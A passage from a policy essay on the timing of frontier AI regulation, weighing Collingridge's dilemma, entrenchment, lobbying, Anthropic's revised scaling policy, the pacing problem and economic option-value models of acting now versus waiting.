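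This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the report also warns that a serious harm might come before anyone has prepared for it, even if the technology is still easy to control.

One response is to treat each risk separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. This is sensible, but someone still has to judge which harms would come with enough warning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) instead emphasises early risk assessment and better access to information. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to give researchers evidence.

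Casper and colleagues make the strongest case against waiting for proof. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. Much of the research also depends on industry money. For example, one of the biology trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though the funders had no authority over the design. A legislature that acts only on existing evidence may therefore overlook risks that companies would prefer not to study.

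Industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of AI regulation have used similar language. The comparison shows that such demands can be insincere, but not that they are in this case. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the evidence that AI will help someone cause a catastrophe is much weaker.

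More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which help governments find out what they don't know. They list fifteen goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

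Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. It said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that its proposed milestones were too vague to act on, and that it didn't disclose five of its authors' company ties. The second objection is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the article's argument is right. All seventeen authors and three others published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal *Science* in 2025.

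The two groups seem to agree more than this criticism suggests. The 2024 article also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues note that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Both groups would ask for more evidence before a government bans a model than before it requires a report. They still disagree about whether governments should make developers produce the evidence now or mainly encourage researchers to collect it.

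Casper and colleagues also defend compute thresholds for process rules. They say that if the threshold is wrong, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, a negligible burden next to the risks of AI. This is convincing for models that the threshold covers by mistake, but not for models that it misses, the problem that reasoning models create. A register would still be better than nothing, but officials would have to remember that it was incomplete.

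### Whether early mistakes last

Some critics of early regulation think its mistakes will last. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that prescriptive rules risk "freezing early assumptions into law", and Leicht worries that misguided barriers will become hard to remove. Whether they are right depends on the kind of mistake, since a law can waste money, create a false sense of safety, or block a better rule.

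The most likely harm from an early law is probably wasted money, which is also the easiest to stop. If a developer has to test and document a harmless model, the expense ends when the legislature repeals the duty. A substantive rule could do much more harm. If a 2025 law had stopped models from answering questions about growing cells, students and researchers would have lost help with routine work, and the biology trial suggests that safety might have improved only a little.

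An early law can also create a false sense of safety, which is harder to notice. Officials who receive reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations might believe they are watching the whole frontier, while a dangerous reasoning model falls below the threshold. They might also trust the reports too much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing threshold regimes have no independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

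Still, a weak law does this damage only if people would have been more alert without it. Without the law, officials might have received no reports at all. The danger is probably greatest when a law produces a reassuring verdict, such as a pass mark, and smaller when it produces information that outsiders can question.

A rule that blocks a better one would be the strongest reason for delay, because the original mistake would then persist. It could happen if the wrong rule becomes entrenched, or if legislators use up their political capital on it and don't return to the subject. But there are examples of early rules that governments replaced or built on:

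- In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, although Caputo notes that agencies still had to rescind many of the rules that followed from it.
- In China, the government created a registry of algorithms in 2021 and later extended it to frontier models. Caputo thinks that this experience may make China better prepared than other countries for a change in how developers improve AI.
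- In the EU, officials used the code of practice to adapt the AI Act's rules to newer kinds of system.

These cases are only a few years old, so they can't show how hard a rule would be to change after a decade. An executive order is also much easier to revoke than a statute. The cases still suggest that an early rule can leave a government with staff, records and powers that it can use for a better rule later.

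An early law is more likely to block a better rule when it also forbids alternatives. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, would have barred states from imposing certain duties. If a state had discovered a dangerous model below the bill's threshold, it might have been unable to impose those duties on the developer until Congress changed the law.

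## How waiting makes control harder

A legislature that waits avoids some early mistakes, but it may find frontier AI harder to control when it acts. Collingridge blamed entrenchment, which happens in several ways in frontier AI: companies sink money into equipment, customers come to rely on particular models, companies and investors pay for political influence, developers publish models they can't take back, and rivals push one another to go faster. Most of these make a later law more expensive or harder to pass, and a few put some outcomes beyond the control of any law.

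### Money already spent

A company that has already built something usually has more to lose from a new rule than one that is still planning. Suppose a developer is considering a $10 billion data centre that would earn $15 billion over its life, after running costs. A safety rule would cut those earnings to $8 billion. If the rule is introduced before construction, the developer cancels the project and gives up a $5 billion profit. If it is introduced afterwards, the developer loses $2 billion instead of making that profit. This leaves it $7 billion worse off, so it will presumably fight the rule harder.

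The AI industry has grown quickly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that the computing used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that corporate investment has risen more than tenfold. Investors also have more to lose. The market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

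Market value is a poor measure of sunk capital, though, because it mostly reflects what investors expect. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That loss did not reduce the number of chips its customers had already bought.

Sunk capital can even help a regulator. A data centre can't move abroad, and the developer in the example would keep running it under the new rule, since earning $8 billion beats earning nothing. A government that can withstand the lobbying can therefore impose quite expensive safeguards on existing facilities without making them shut down.

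### Customers who depend on a model

A hospital that builds its records system around one model has to test the system again, and perhaps retrain its staff, whenever that model changes. A safety rule that took the model off the market would force this work on the hospital, which did nothing to create the risk. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers in many fields build on the same few foundation models, so a fault in one model can spread to all the applications that use it. A regulator who withdrew a faulty model would therefore interrupt all those applications at once.

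Governments are also customers of AI developers. In summer 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. In February 2026, the defense secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Officials warned that they might label the company a supply chain risk, which could shut it out of defense work, or use emergency production powers to gain more control over its products. Part of the government was pressing a developer to remove restrictions that other officials were considering making mandatory.

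The contracts don't show how dependent the department had become, because $200 million is a spending limit, not the amount spent. The two threats don't show it either, because excluding Anthropic would make sense only if the military could manage without its models, and compelling it would make sense only if the military needed them. With four suppliers, the department probably depends more on the technology than on any one company.

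### Lobbying and election money

A federal bill is easier to stop or dilute than to pass because it must get through both houses of Congress and survive a possible presidential veto, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains. A company that is happy with the current law has to win at only one of these stages.

AI developers lobby in Washington much more than they used to. Anthropic's federal lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, a total of $5.79 million based on the companies' filings. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a total of about $7.5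 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods.

Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that more than 3,500 lobbyists across all industries, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year.

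Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that declared spending totals like these don't show that a company got what it wanted, or even whether it supported or opposed a bill. Nvidia did get something it wanted in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive. The timing suggests that the lobbying helped, but the administration may have had other reasons.

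Lobbying can also affect how officials read uncertain evidence. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can stand and political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range of estimates. A test for a dangerous AI capability can leave a similarly wide range. When it does, the information problem and the power problem reinforce each other, because a richer industry can push harder for the reassuring interpretation.

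In elections, AI money has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a fundraising network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it spent more than $63 million. When Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, ran for Congress, Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost his primary.

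Public First spends money to support regulation, contrary to the claim one advocacy group's head made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Public First's donors are also largely people who made their money in technology and want AI to succeed.

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats, so it is difficult to tell what effect the money had. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, a week before the election, that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

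### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can filter or withdraw a model that it runs itself, but it can't recall copies of published weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January and that lag held, anyone could download a model with the same ability around May.

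Legislatures are much slower. Illinois set its framework and audit duties to take effect more than a year after enactment. With a similar delay, even a law passed the day the closed model appeared could take effect too late.

The four-month figure is an overall estimate, so the lag for a particular ability could be longer or shorter. Large models also need expensive hardware, and a government could still restrict access to it or stop the developer from publishing the next model. These measures might reduce the harm, but they couldn't retrieve the copies. Officials therefore have to decide whether a model is safe to publish before anyone publishes it. That doesn't justify banning every open release, since many published models are useful and pose little danger.

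### Rivalry and Anthropic's pledge

Voluntary practice may weaken while legislators make up their minds, though some people expect it to hold steady or improve. The clearest evidence of this risk is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released the first version in September 2023 and wanted risk governance to be "exportable", so that others could adopt it (Anthropic 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

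Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, the company won't necessarily pause if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. It will instead publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" describing its planned safety work, and regular "Risk Reports" on what its models can do.

Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every frontier developer, so a careful company that stops alone falls behind while the others carry on. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company also complained that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth, while discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction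 at the federal level".

Anthropic gave the lack of a federal law as one of its reasons for weakening its policy. Its dispute with the Pentagon was under way the same week, but Anthropic didn't mention the dispute in its explanation, and the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the change.

The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

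The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for giving up hard commitments, but credits its original policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and with inspiring California and New York to require them. The law a legislature gets by copying industry practice therefore depends on when it copies. In 2024 it could have copied a duty to pause, whereas in March 2026 it would have found a duty to publish roadmaps and reports.

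Practice can also become stricter. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But the pause is voluntary, so the company can end it. A law that bound all its competitors would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing, at least within one country, but an American law might not reach the Chinese developers Anthropic also competes with.

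Rivalry between countries can strengthen control as well as weaken it. American politicians often cite competition with China as a reason to avoid burdening their own companies, but it also leads them to restrict chip exports. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Officials can cancel permission for an unshipped chip far more easily than they can recover one from a Chinese data centre.

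### When the cost of delay multiplies

Kolt and colleagues argue that waiting could be worse than these examples suggest, because late intervention may no longer work at all. They regard AI as a complex system, one whose many interacting parts make its overall behaviour hard to predict. In such systems, damage can cause further damage and spread between connected parts. Their main analogy is a pandemic. Closing a border can stop an outbreak while cases are few and officials know little about the disease, but it achieves little once the disease has spread widely and they know much more.

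They also argue that the cost of acting early often adds up at a steady rate, while the cost of delay can multiply. For example, a fault in a widely used AI system might do $1 million of damage in its first month, and a precaution against it might cost $10 million a month. If the damage doubles every month, it totals about $4.1 billion after a year, while the precaution costs $120 million. But if monthly damage grows by $1 million each month, it totals $78 million, and the precaution isn't worth its price.

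The conclusion therefore depends on how the harm spreads. Kolt and colleagues accept this and say that systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks, but they don't measure how fast any actual AI harm has spread. The pandemic analogy is also imperfect, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, which nobody can do with a virus. The analogy fits better when a model's weights have been published, or when people have connected a system to power grids and financial markets.

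An early rule may also do more harm each year if it blocks a better one. The argument for acting early is strongest for giving officials the power and staff to intervene quickly, which Kolt and colleagues recommend. In their example, regulators tighten a safety standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. A legislature could hardly react that fast, but an agency could if the legislature had already given it the authority.

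### Early rules can protect incumbents

Early regulation can also strengthen the companies it is meant to control. Many compliance costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. If audits, tests and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent. The revenue threshold in the three state laws spares start-ups most of this burden, but a company that has just crossed it still pays a much larger share of its revenue than the market leader does.

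Legislators may also base the rules on what the leading companies already do, as the three states did with safety frameworks. A newcomer that prefers to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data might then have to produce a document designed for companies that rely on testing and filters.

Developers also take part in the drafting. In October 2026 someone leaked an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. The company promised to revise it after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's lobbyists discussed antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Such protection could help developers warn each other about dangers, but it might also help the largest ones coordinate against smaller rivals.

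The leading AI companies are divided over safety laws. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign for light regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive helped fund the campaign for stricter rules. This division is only weak evidence against the worry that safety laws mainly protect the leading companies, since a company can oppose one law and still benefit from another. Waiting doesn't remove that worry, because these companies may be even larger, with more lobbyists, when a later legislature starts drafting. The worry is a better reason to exempt small companies and consult outsiders than to delay.

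### When opinion turns

Established companies don't always win. In the pollution cases where Parson found that regulators caught up, supporters of regulation often failed in their first attempt or two. But as an industry grew, it could no longer claim that its emissions were too small to matter, and cleaner methods undermined its claim that controls were impossible or too expensive. AI developers could lose the same two arguments as their models spread and safeguards improve.

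A powerful company's position can weaken quickly, as Nvidia's did in 2026. In late October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive at one of Nvidia's major customers to be a Chinese intelligence asset. By the end of November, the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad and had put that customer on a trade blacklist. Members of both parties were trying to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill.

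The Commerce Department could act within weeks because it already had the legal powers it needed, while the stricter controls still had to get through Congress. The episode is therefore better evidence that a government can use existing powers against an established company than that it can create new powers.

Public opinion can also discourage political donations. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Bores. By the midterms, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Even so, Leading the Future's spokesman argued that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats won control of the Senate but have only 56 seats.

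### What a later law can still change

| What happens during the delay | What a government can still do | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes dangerous weights | Restrict hardware and stop further releases | No, for copies that people have downloaded |
| A company exports advanced chips | Cancel unused licences and block new sales | Mostly not, once the chips have arrived |
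| Companies build data centres | Require safeguards, perhaps with compensation | Yes, but owners have more to lose |
| Customers come to depend on a model | Phase in the rule while they switch | Yes, at a cost that grows with use |
| Companies and investors build political influence | Pass a law when opinion or the majority changes | Yes, but it may take years |
| A developer weakens its voluntary policy | Make the older, stricter version compulsory | Yes, though fewer companies may be following it |

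Rivalry isn't in the table because it mainly speeds up the other changes. A government can also fail to reverse a change that is reversible in principle. If opponents can always find 41 senators to block a bill, customers and investors will keep adding to the cost of a future law, and developers will keep deciding for themselves which models to publish.

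## The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can follow, so that laws are out of date by the time they apply, or don't exist when people need them. The pacing problem is about relative speed, whereas Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects become clear only after it has become hard to control. Some writers treat the two as one problem. People who accept the pacing problem disagree about whether it is a reason to legislate early or to rely on voluntary rules.

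### The claim and its evidence

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the pacing problem. In the introduction, Andrew Askland writes that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already moving away from the categories in the rules. His example is privacy rules, which restrict particular technologies and practices that soon change.

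Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argues that technology is accelerating while the law is, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems are governed by outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, illustrates the first claim in a 2018 essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front with the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how US agencies have to analyse costs, review drafts internally and prepare for lawsuits before they finish even a routine rule, so they increasingly issue informal guidance instead. But legal scholars still dispute how much rulemaking has slowed, and why.

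A rule can stay in force long after the science behind it has changed. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. They soon learned that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the rule, which it didn't do until 1996.

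Downes put the general idea more simply in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Whether this means the gap must keep widening depends on how one measures it. Suppose a technology doubles in power every year and a law always takes three years. Each time a law passes, the technology will be eight times as powerful as it was when legislators started work on that law. That ratio grows only if the technology starts doubling faster or laws start taking longer, so Marchant's claim that lawmaking is slowing matters more than it first appears to.

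### One problem or two?

In another 2018 post on Technology Liberation Front, Thierer argues that the Collingridge dilemma is "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", except that it puts more stress on how people come to rely on a technology and implies a solution, which is to control new technologies early.

Three lengths of time help to test this. Let *K* be how long people take to discover a technology's harms, *L* how long a government then needs to pass a law and start enforcing it, and *E* how long the technology takes to become too entrenched to control at a reasonable cost. If legislators wait until they know the harms, the law arrives in time only if

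*K* + *L* < *E*.

Collingridge's worry is that *K* alone is longer than *E*, so even an instant law would be too late. The pacing problem is mainly about *L*. If *K* is two years, *L* is four and *E* is five, the law arrives a year late, but a legislature twice as fast would have been in time. If *K* is six years, no legislature could work fast enough.

The motor car is closer to the second case, because governments had decades to pass laws about it but for much of that time nobody knew what the laws should prevent. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, which is closer to the first, officials knew what conduct they objected to and already had a law against it. But the appeals court complained in 2001 that it was judging events from six years earlier, a very long time in the computer industry.

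The two problems are different, but they affect each other. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* explains that regulators often lag on purpose, because they want to see whether a technology succeeds and what risks it creates before they write rules for it. Part of the legal delay therefore comes from the information problem. Lobbying can also lengthen *L*, and a technology that spreads quickly has a shorter *E*. Carvão and colleagues accordingly treat the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma.

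Thierer is right that many people who cite the dilemma want early control, often under the precautionary principle, which would hold back an innovation until its developers can show it is safe. But Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions easy to correct. This also helps with a part of the pacing problem that the inequality leaves out, since a law can arrive in time and still go out of date, as the food additive rule did.

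### The speed of frontier AI

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall between these two rates. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter 80 per cent success threshold. Anthropic's estimate in June was roughly four months.

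The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission could start enforcing it against general-purpose models in August 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they double six times over those 24 months, a 64-fold increase. The table starts from a hypothetical model with a time horizon of 15 minutes.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in time horizon | A 15-minute horizon becomes |
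|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 times | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | 16 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | Nearly 300 times | About 74 hours |

Developers' duties under the Act began a year before enforcement did. Over those 12 months, the horizon would have grown 8 times at the four-month rate, or about 3 times at the seven-month rate. Detailed requirements drafted with the models of 2024 in mind would have applied to very different models. For example, a safety test built around tasks of a few minutes might reveal little about a model that can work through a two-day project.

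But the calculation doesn't show that the Act was 64 times out of date, because nobody has found that a model with a horizon 64 times as long is 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are a poor guide to whether a model can help a novice grow a virus. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can use them to confirm how far the best models had come by the time enforcement began.

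More importantly, a law doesn't have to keep up with every capability. A duty to report serious incidents works the same for a model with a 15-minute horizon as for one with a 16-hour horizon. Rapid AI progress is a problem mainly for provisions that depend on a technical fact, such as a compute threshold or a required test.

### Soft law or early law

Some conclude that governments should rely on soft law because statutes age too quickly. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Hagemann, Skees and Thierer looked at driverless cars, commercial drones, internet-connected devices and medical technology. They found that soft law had already become the main way of governing new technology in the United States. They also expected it to replace traditional regulation in many more industries "for better or worse", which was a forecast as much as a recommendation.

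In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, Thierer (2020) argues for soft law because officials, companies and other interested groups can revise a code or a guidance document without a full rulemaking process. He admits that soft law is less precise and harder to enforce, and calls it a second-best solution. But he thinks it should be compared with what would exist otherwise, which in many cases may be nothing.

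Thierer predicted in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) that soft law would become the dominant approach for AI too. So far, this has held for the US federal government but not for California, New York or Illinois.

The flexibility of soft law also lets companies abandon their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Thierer himself notes that soft law often develops "in the shadow of hard law". If companies cooperate partly to avoid legislation, soft law may stop working once a government gives up on legislating.

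Others conclude that legislatures should start early because statutes take years. Thierer's 2018 post quotes Nathan Cortez, who argues that new technologies can benefit from "decisive, well-timed regulation", and John Frank Weaver, who wrote in 2014 that governments should regulate AI "early and often". The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield is more optimistic about law than most writers on the pacing problem, but he also warns that society will lose touch with its tools unless it starts overhauling the law now.

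A legislature that waits for clear evidence of harm before starting work needs *K* plus *L* to pass a law. If it starts at once, the two periods overlap, and the law arrives in time as long as both *K* and *L* are shorter than *E*. In the earlier example, with *K* at two years, *L* at four and *E* at five, the law would arrive after four years instead of six, and so a year before the technology became entrenched.

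The drawback is that legislators have to start writing the law before they know what the harm is. The duties must therefore be general enough to cover harms nobody has identified yet, and a court or regulator must work out later what they require.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which settles in advance what people must do, and a standard, which states a principle for someone to apply later. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998, is a standard. For frontier AI, a duty to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a rule, and a duty to take reasonable care is a standard.

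Dickinson draws on the economist Louis Kaplow, who found that rules take more effort to make and standards take more effort to apply. A rule is usually better when the same situation comes up often, because legislators do the work once and everyone can rely on it. When the technology keeps changing, legislators have to keep redoing that work, so a standard looks more attractive.

Dickinson uses this to argue against both early AI laws and new AI agencies. He thinks the laws of negligence, product liability, contract and fraud already impose the general duties, and that courts can apply them to each new technology as disputes arise. He would let innovation go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm.

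This approach is reasonable for the many harms small enough for a company to pay for afterwards. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, since a court can't compensate people who have died and a developer may not have enough money to compensate everyone else. Negligence law by itself also doesn't make a developer tell the government what its tests found. And courts can be slow, as the Microsoft case showed.

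### Laws that kept up and laws that didn't

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as an example of swift action and arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Governments agreed to it only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, but 13 years after other scientists had warned about the chemicals responsible. That delay is partly why Parson counted ozone depletion among the risks that societies had handled badly.

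California's SB 53 also came fairly quickly, taking effect 20 months after developers made similar promises in Seoul. Legislators saved time by copying existing practice. A law that set its own safety thresholds would probably have taken longer and become outdated sooner.

Regulating quickly can also do damage. Chesterman blames a 2001 moratorium for the United States falling behind in stem-cell research. He contrasts this with social media, where governments did little for two decades and are now struggling to address the harms.

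General wording has a mixed record too. Chesterman thinks AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing law already covers, and that legislators can often fix the exceptions by changing a few words. For instance, maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which is a problem for ships that sail themselves. Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, but Dickinson describes how home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes nobody had foreseen.

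A general law can also become too broad without anyone changing it. In 1984 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. Few people had computers then, but once almost everyone did, a literal reading of the law meant that people risked jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting the wrong website at work. The Supreme Court did not reject a broad reading until 2021, saying it would have covered a "breathtaking amount" of ordinary computer use.

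A vague duty on AI developers could spread in the same way if models that only a few companies can build today become cheap enough for thousands to build. The legislature could reduce this risk by limiting the duty to the largest developers, but it would then have to set a threshold and update it.

Chesterman expects product liability and human rights law to deal with unsafe products and biased decisions once governments make sure these laws apply to AI. He thinks the main gap is the lack of agreed limits on AI that people could not control or contain. If he is right, the case for new law is strongest for a fairly small set of extreme risks, where it would be unwise to wait for victims to seek compensation in court.

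## Economic models of acting now or waiting

Legislators deciding when to regulate AI don't know whether a risk is real, or whether they will still be able to act once they find out. Economists have modelled such decisions since the 1970s, first for wilderness and pollution and more recently for AI. Their models lead to different recommendations, mostly because the economists assume different things about what people can undo and how they learn.

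### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a government that can develop a wilderness area now or later but can't restore it afterwards. If the government will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now is worth more than an ordinary comparison of expected benefits suggests. They called the extra amount quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so it exists only if the delay brings new information.

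Suppose a dam would bring a country $60 million in benefits. The valley it would flood, if left alone, is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 million or nothing. The valley's expected value is $50 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the dam. But suppose the government can wait until it knows the valley's value, and the delay would reduce the dam's benefits by $5 million. Half the time it would keep a valley worth $100 million, and half the time it would build a dam worth $55 million, for an average of $77.5 million. If it waited and learned nothing, it would build the dam and get $55 million. The difference of $22.5 million is the quasi-option value.

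Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that could open a copper mine has something like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. The company uses up this "real option" when it opens the mine, so it should wait until the mine's expected profit is large enough to make up for losing the option, rather than open the mine as soon as it expects any profit.

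Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two ideas differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the government waits. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of waiting when learning is possible. For the dam, waiting and learning brings in $77.5 million and building at once brings in $60 million, so the net value is $17.5 million. This is $5 million lower than the quasi-option value because it subtracts the cost of the delay.

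### Two irreversibilities

Someone who thinks deploying AI is the irreversible step will want to regulate early, while someone who thinks passing a law is the irreversible step will want to wait. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the working paper for an article he published in 2000, showed that both can be right. A pollution law can force a power company to install equipment whose cost it can't recover if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But pollution can also do lasting damage, which is a reason to act now.

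In Pindyck's simplest model, the harm from each ton of pollution rises and falls unpredictably. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would adopt the policy as soon as the expected benefits exceeded the cost. Pindyck found that the government should instead wait until the harm reaches that level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1). If the harm is as likely to drift up as down,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*d*/σ²),

where *d* is the yearly discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the harm. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, γ is 2 and the multiplier is also 2. A policy that would normally be worth adopting when pollution does $16 of harm per ton each year should wait until it does $32. With volatility of 40 per cent, it should wait until the harm is about $60. A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, found a mistake in his solution for harm that grows with the square of the pollution,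 but confirmed this simpler version.

Pindyck's second model is closer to the choice a legislature faces. In Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, a government can adopt a $2 billion policy now or decide in ten years. Each ton of pollution now does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years this will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability. The policy's expected benefits are $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

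If the government waits, it avoids paying $2 billion now but has a 50 per cent chance of paying it in ten years, when $2 billion will be worth about $1.34 billion in today's money. The expected saving is therefore $2 billion minus half of $1.34 billion, or $1.33 billion. The government has to weigh this saving against the extra harm from ten more years of pollution, some of which will linger.

| Case | Saving from waiting | Extra harm from waiting | Better choice |
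|---|---|---|---|
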